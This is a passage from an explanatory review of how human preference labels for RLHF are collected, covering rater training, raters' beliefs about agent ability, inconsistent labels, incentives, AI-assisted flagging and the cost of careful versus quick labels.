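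Training people in regret did not change their choices in the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, which would mean the training itself left people less able to concentrate on the comparisons. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated their own skill at the calculation lower. But 2.4 is close to "very easy", and the untrained group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, so there was also less room for improvement.

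Raters who learn to fit a model may stop expressing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their changes avoid this because they affect only how a person turns a reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. This is plausible in their experiments, where every participant was told the rewards. With real raters, nobody can observe the reward function to check that it stayed the same.

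Their survey also shows that some models suit people better than others. People trained in regret rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned at 6.3 on average, where 7 means "always agreed", compared with 4.2 for those trained in partial return. Someone who follows a rule they often disagree with is reporting the result of a calculation, and the developer must interpret the label that way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of label, since partial return shows which outcomes are better and regret shows which decisions are better.

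No wording of the question is neutral, so the objection also applies to ordinary practice. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that collecting feedback for language models is partly survey research and partly content moderation. Developers choose the raters, tell them in advance what counts as good behaviour, and then filter or merge their disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey research standards in defining what a question measures, whom the raters represent, and how to combine and interpret their answers. They call for much more disclosure, which would at least let outsiders see how the instructions shaped the labels.

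### Telling raters what the agent can do

A rater who judges a driving clip may also consider what the car would do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly but worse if it sometimes swerves. A rater who overestimates the car's driving ability may choose the cliff road, and the car may go over the edge.

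Their model keeps the logistic formula but replaces optimal behaviour with the behaviour that the rater expects from the agent. It scores each action by how much better or worse it is than what the rater expects the agent to normally do. The ideal belief about the agent is the one whose labels produce the best agent when it is trained on the available comparisons. Raters should assume that the agent will act optimally if labels are unlimited and free of error and the agent can learn any behaviour, but they often should not if the agent cannot learn every behaviour.

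Dandekar and colleagues also bound the harm from a wrong belief. If a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one state by δ, the trained agent loses at most

δ / (1 − discount factor).

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1 could lead to a loss of up to 100. The proof assumes single-step segments, labels without random error, and an agent that follows every label, so it provides little information about the typical loss.

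They measured typical losses in a simulated grid with a reward of 200 at the goal and −200 at each of two cliff squares. The agent took a random action some of the time, and simulated raters either knew how often this happened or assumed a different rate.

| Share of random actions | Agent's average return if raters assume no random actions | Agent's average return if raters know the true share |
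|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent helped raters with the two clumsiest agents, though by slightly more than 1 point at most. For the agent with 10% random actions, it was better for raters to assume perfection. Too little confidence could do more harm, since a flawless agent earned only 3.47 when raters believed that half its actions were random. These results support telling raters about serious limitations, but only weakly support general warnings that the agent may fail.

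Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to judge 15 pairs of simulated driving clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Before judging, some people watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no video. After attention checks and balancing of the groups, 138 people remained, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

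Besides changing beliefs about the car, the crash video may have reminded people how bad accidents are, which would make them give more weight to safety whoever was driving. Either way, the choices shifted in a consistent direction, so a learner that assumes an optimal agent would treat the extra caution as part of the reward.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations, such as a vehicle's unusually wide turning circle. They also suggest collecting labels in rounds and showing raters the agent's latest behaviour before each round. Instructions should also make clear whether raters are judging the clip itself or teaching the agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system.

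### Labels with no preference behind them

Clear instructions do not help if the rater has no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels used to train AI systems have the same problem. They distinguish four kinds of answers: those with no preference behind them, preferences that people construct on the spot, errors such as not reading the text, and genuine preferences.

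Ghafouri and colleagues drew some of their evidence from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that people rated from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no preference and 14 as reflecting a preference constructed on the spot. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common such labels are overall. Ghafouri and colleagues also used the type of content to assign these categories, so their finding that greetings tend to get ratings that reflect no preference is partly circular.

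In a second dataset, PluriHarms, about 90 to 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show the difference between a low β and a shifted η. For two questions about finding flaws in software, people often rated the two wordings very differently, but the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), so the errors mostly cancelled out. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, because the wording had moved people in the same direction. Adding more raters would not remove that difference.

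Ghafouri and colleagues then scored each annotator's inconsistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a topic with how much random sets of their own ratings varied. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

This measure may penalise careful raters. Requests on one topic can differ greatly in severity, and a rater who notices will give more varied ratings than one who rates everything on the topic as very harmful. In a simulation with five annotators per request, using only the consistent half of the annotators reversed 17 verdicts and using only the inconsistent half reversed 11, so some of the reversals may come from using a smaller group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve reward models.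 They also accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract survey question like those Converse studied.

One proposal for finding labels that don't reflect a real preference is to show raters 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. But raters can have a real preference and still contradict themselves. Under Bradley-Terry with β = 1, a rater who sees the same pair twice makes the same choice 79% of the time if the reward gap is 2, and only 61% of the time if it is 1. Dropping every pair that gets two different choices would therefore remove many close pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer would never contradict themselves, so repeats can reveal a low β but not a large η.

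Their other remedies change what raters see:

- Leave out greetings and routine exchanges, or ask only whether the reply is acceptable.
- Replace words such as "helpful" with concrete criteria and examples.
- Let raters say that they are unsure, and do not penalise them for it.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend these changes but did not test them. An "unsure" option could greatly increase the information in each label. Suppose one in ten raters notices a dangerous dose in a medical answer and the rest guess. The safer answer then wins 55% of the time, as if the two were nearly equal. If everyone who would have guessed says "unsure", the safer answer wins every remaining comparison. This works only if raters know they have not checked the dose. Those who think they have read carefully will not use the option, and may prefer the dangerous answer because it sounds more confident.

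People do not always use the "can't tell" option much. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training study, untrained people chose it for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 for those trained in regret and 3 for those trained in partial return. A clearer criterion seems to have made people more decisive, though not necessarily more accurate by their own standards.

### Getting more effort from raters

More time per comparison should raise β, because raters can examine more of the evidence. It may also reduce a bias towards length if they use the time to read to the end. Broukhim and colleagues found that length had a slightly smaller effect on raters who had to hear both answers in full. But raters do not necessarily use a longer time limit. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had 20 minutes and typically took less than two.

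Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to set realistic times, review unusually fast answers and avoid pay that penalises careful work. An hourly wage removes the incentive to hurry but gives raters no reason to concentrate. Paying for accuracy gives them one, and in Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiments, accuracy rose with the reward. In the simplest rational inattention model, checking one label in ten and paying ten times the bonus for it gives the same incentive as checking every label. The checks need trusted answers, however, and if those answers are biased towards longer responses, raters will learn the same bias.

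Checks also raise the average β by removing inattentive raters. Online studies can lose a large share of their participants this way. Dandekar and colleagues excluded 113 of 259, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 in their rewording study. Both tested participants on facts or obviously bad driving. Excluding raters because they disagree with the majority about tone or politics would remove differences of opinion along with mistakes.

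Another way to make judgement easier is to divide it into parts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also recommends separating the dimensions of an annotation task. Suppose one answer leads by 2 on accuracy and the other by 2 on politeness. Raters asked for an overall verdict may split evenly because half think first of accuracy and half of politeness. If they were asked about each quality separately and β is 1, 88% would choose the first answer for accuracy and 88% the second for politeness. Splitting the question therefore raises β for each part and stops the most noticeable quality from deciding the whole verdict. It also takes more time, and someone else must then decide how to weigh accuracy against politeness.

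An AI assistant could mark flaws that raters would otherwise miss, such as the dangerous dose. Suppose each comparison pairs a flawed answer with a sound one, and the assistant flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones. Raters avoid an answer if it is the only one flagged, and otherwise choose the better one 55% of the time. They then choose correctly in 86% of comparisons. If the assistant catches only 5% of the flaws, they choose correctly in 52%, slightly below the 55% they would reach without it. Such assistance raises β when the flags are reliable, but every rater receives the same false alarms, which act as a shared default.

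People can also rely on an assistant instead of checking answers themselves. In the experiment on judging sources described earlier, participants with enough time judged trustworthiness less well with a language model throughout than without one. They used the model as a general aid, so the result may not apply to a tool that only points out possible flaws. A developer can test such a tool by planting known errors in some answers and comparing how raters judge them with and without it.

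### Few careful labels or many quick ones

With any of these changes, the same budget buys fewer labels. When raters are close to evenly split, the number of labels needed to find the better answer is inversely proportional to the square of β, so doubling β means a quarter as many labels are needed. A label that costs k times as much is therefore worth buying if it raises β by a factor of more than the square root of k. Listening took the raters in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment 1.7 times as long as reading, so by this rule it would need to raise β by about 30% to justify the extra time.

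The table compares one careful label, which is right 80% of the time, with a majority vote of five quick labels that each cost a fifth as much.

| Chance that a quick label is right | Majority of five quick labels | One careful label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 80% |
| 60% | 68% | 80% |
| 45% | 41% | 80% |

Quick labels are the better choice for easy comparisons but not for hard ones, especially when a shared bias makes most quick raters wrong, as in the last row.

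Training can also cost less than it appears to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $7.50 for a session of 50 labels with training and $3.75 without. But 10 of 11 recruits trained in regret passed the checks, compared with 9 of 20 in the rewording study's ordinary group. If a developer pays everyone who takes part, a usable label costs about 17 cents in both groups. The group trained in partial return lost 9 of 19 recruits, which raises its cost per usable label to 29 cents. The difference between the two trained groups may be chance because both were so small.

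A reward model also needs labels on a variety of questions. Five quick labels can cover five questions, and a neural network can learn from all of them that factual errors are bad, while one careful label covers only one question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes Anthropic's 2022 decision to prefer diverse, lightly filtered labels to a smaller, more thoroughly validated set. That choice is reasonable if the errors are random and differ between questions, but poor for rare flaws that quick raters consistently miss, because a wider range of questions then gives the model more examples of the same mistake.
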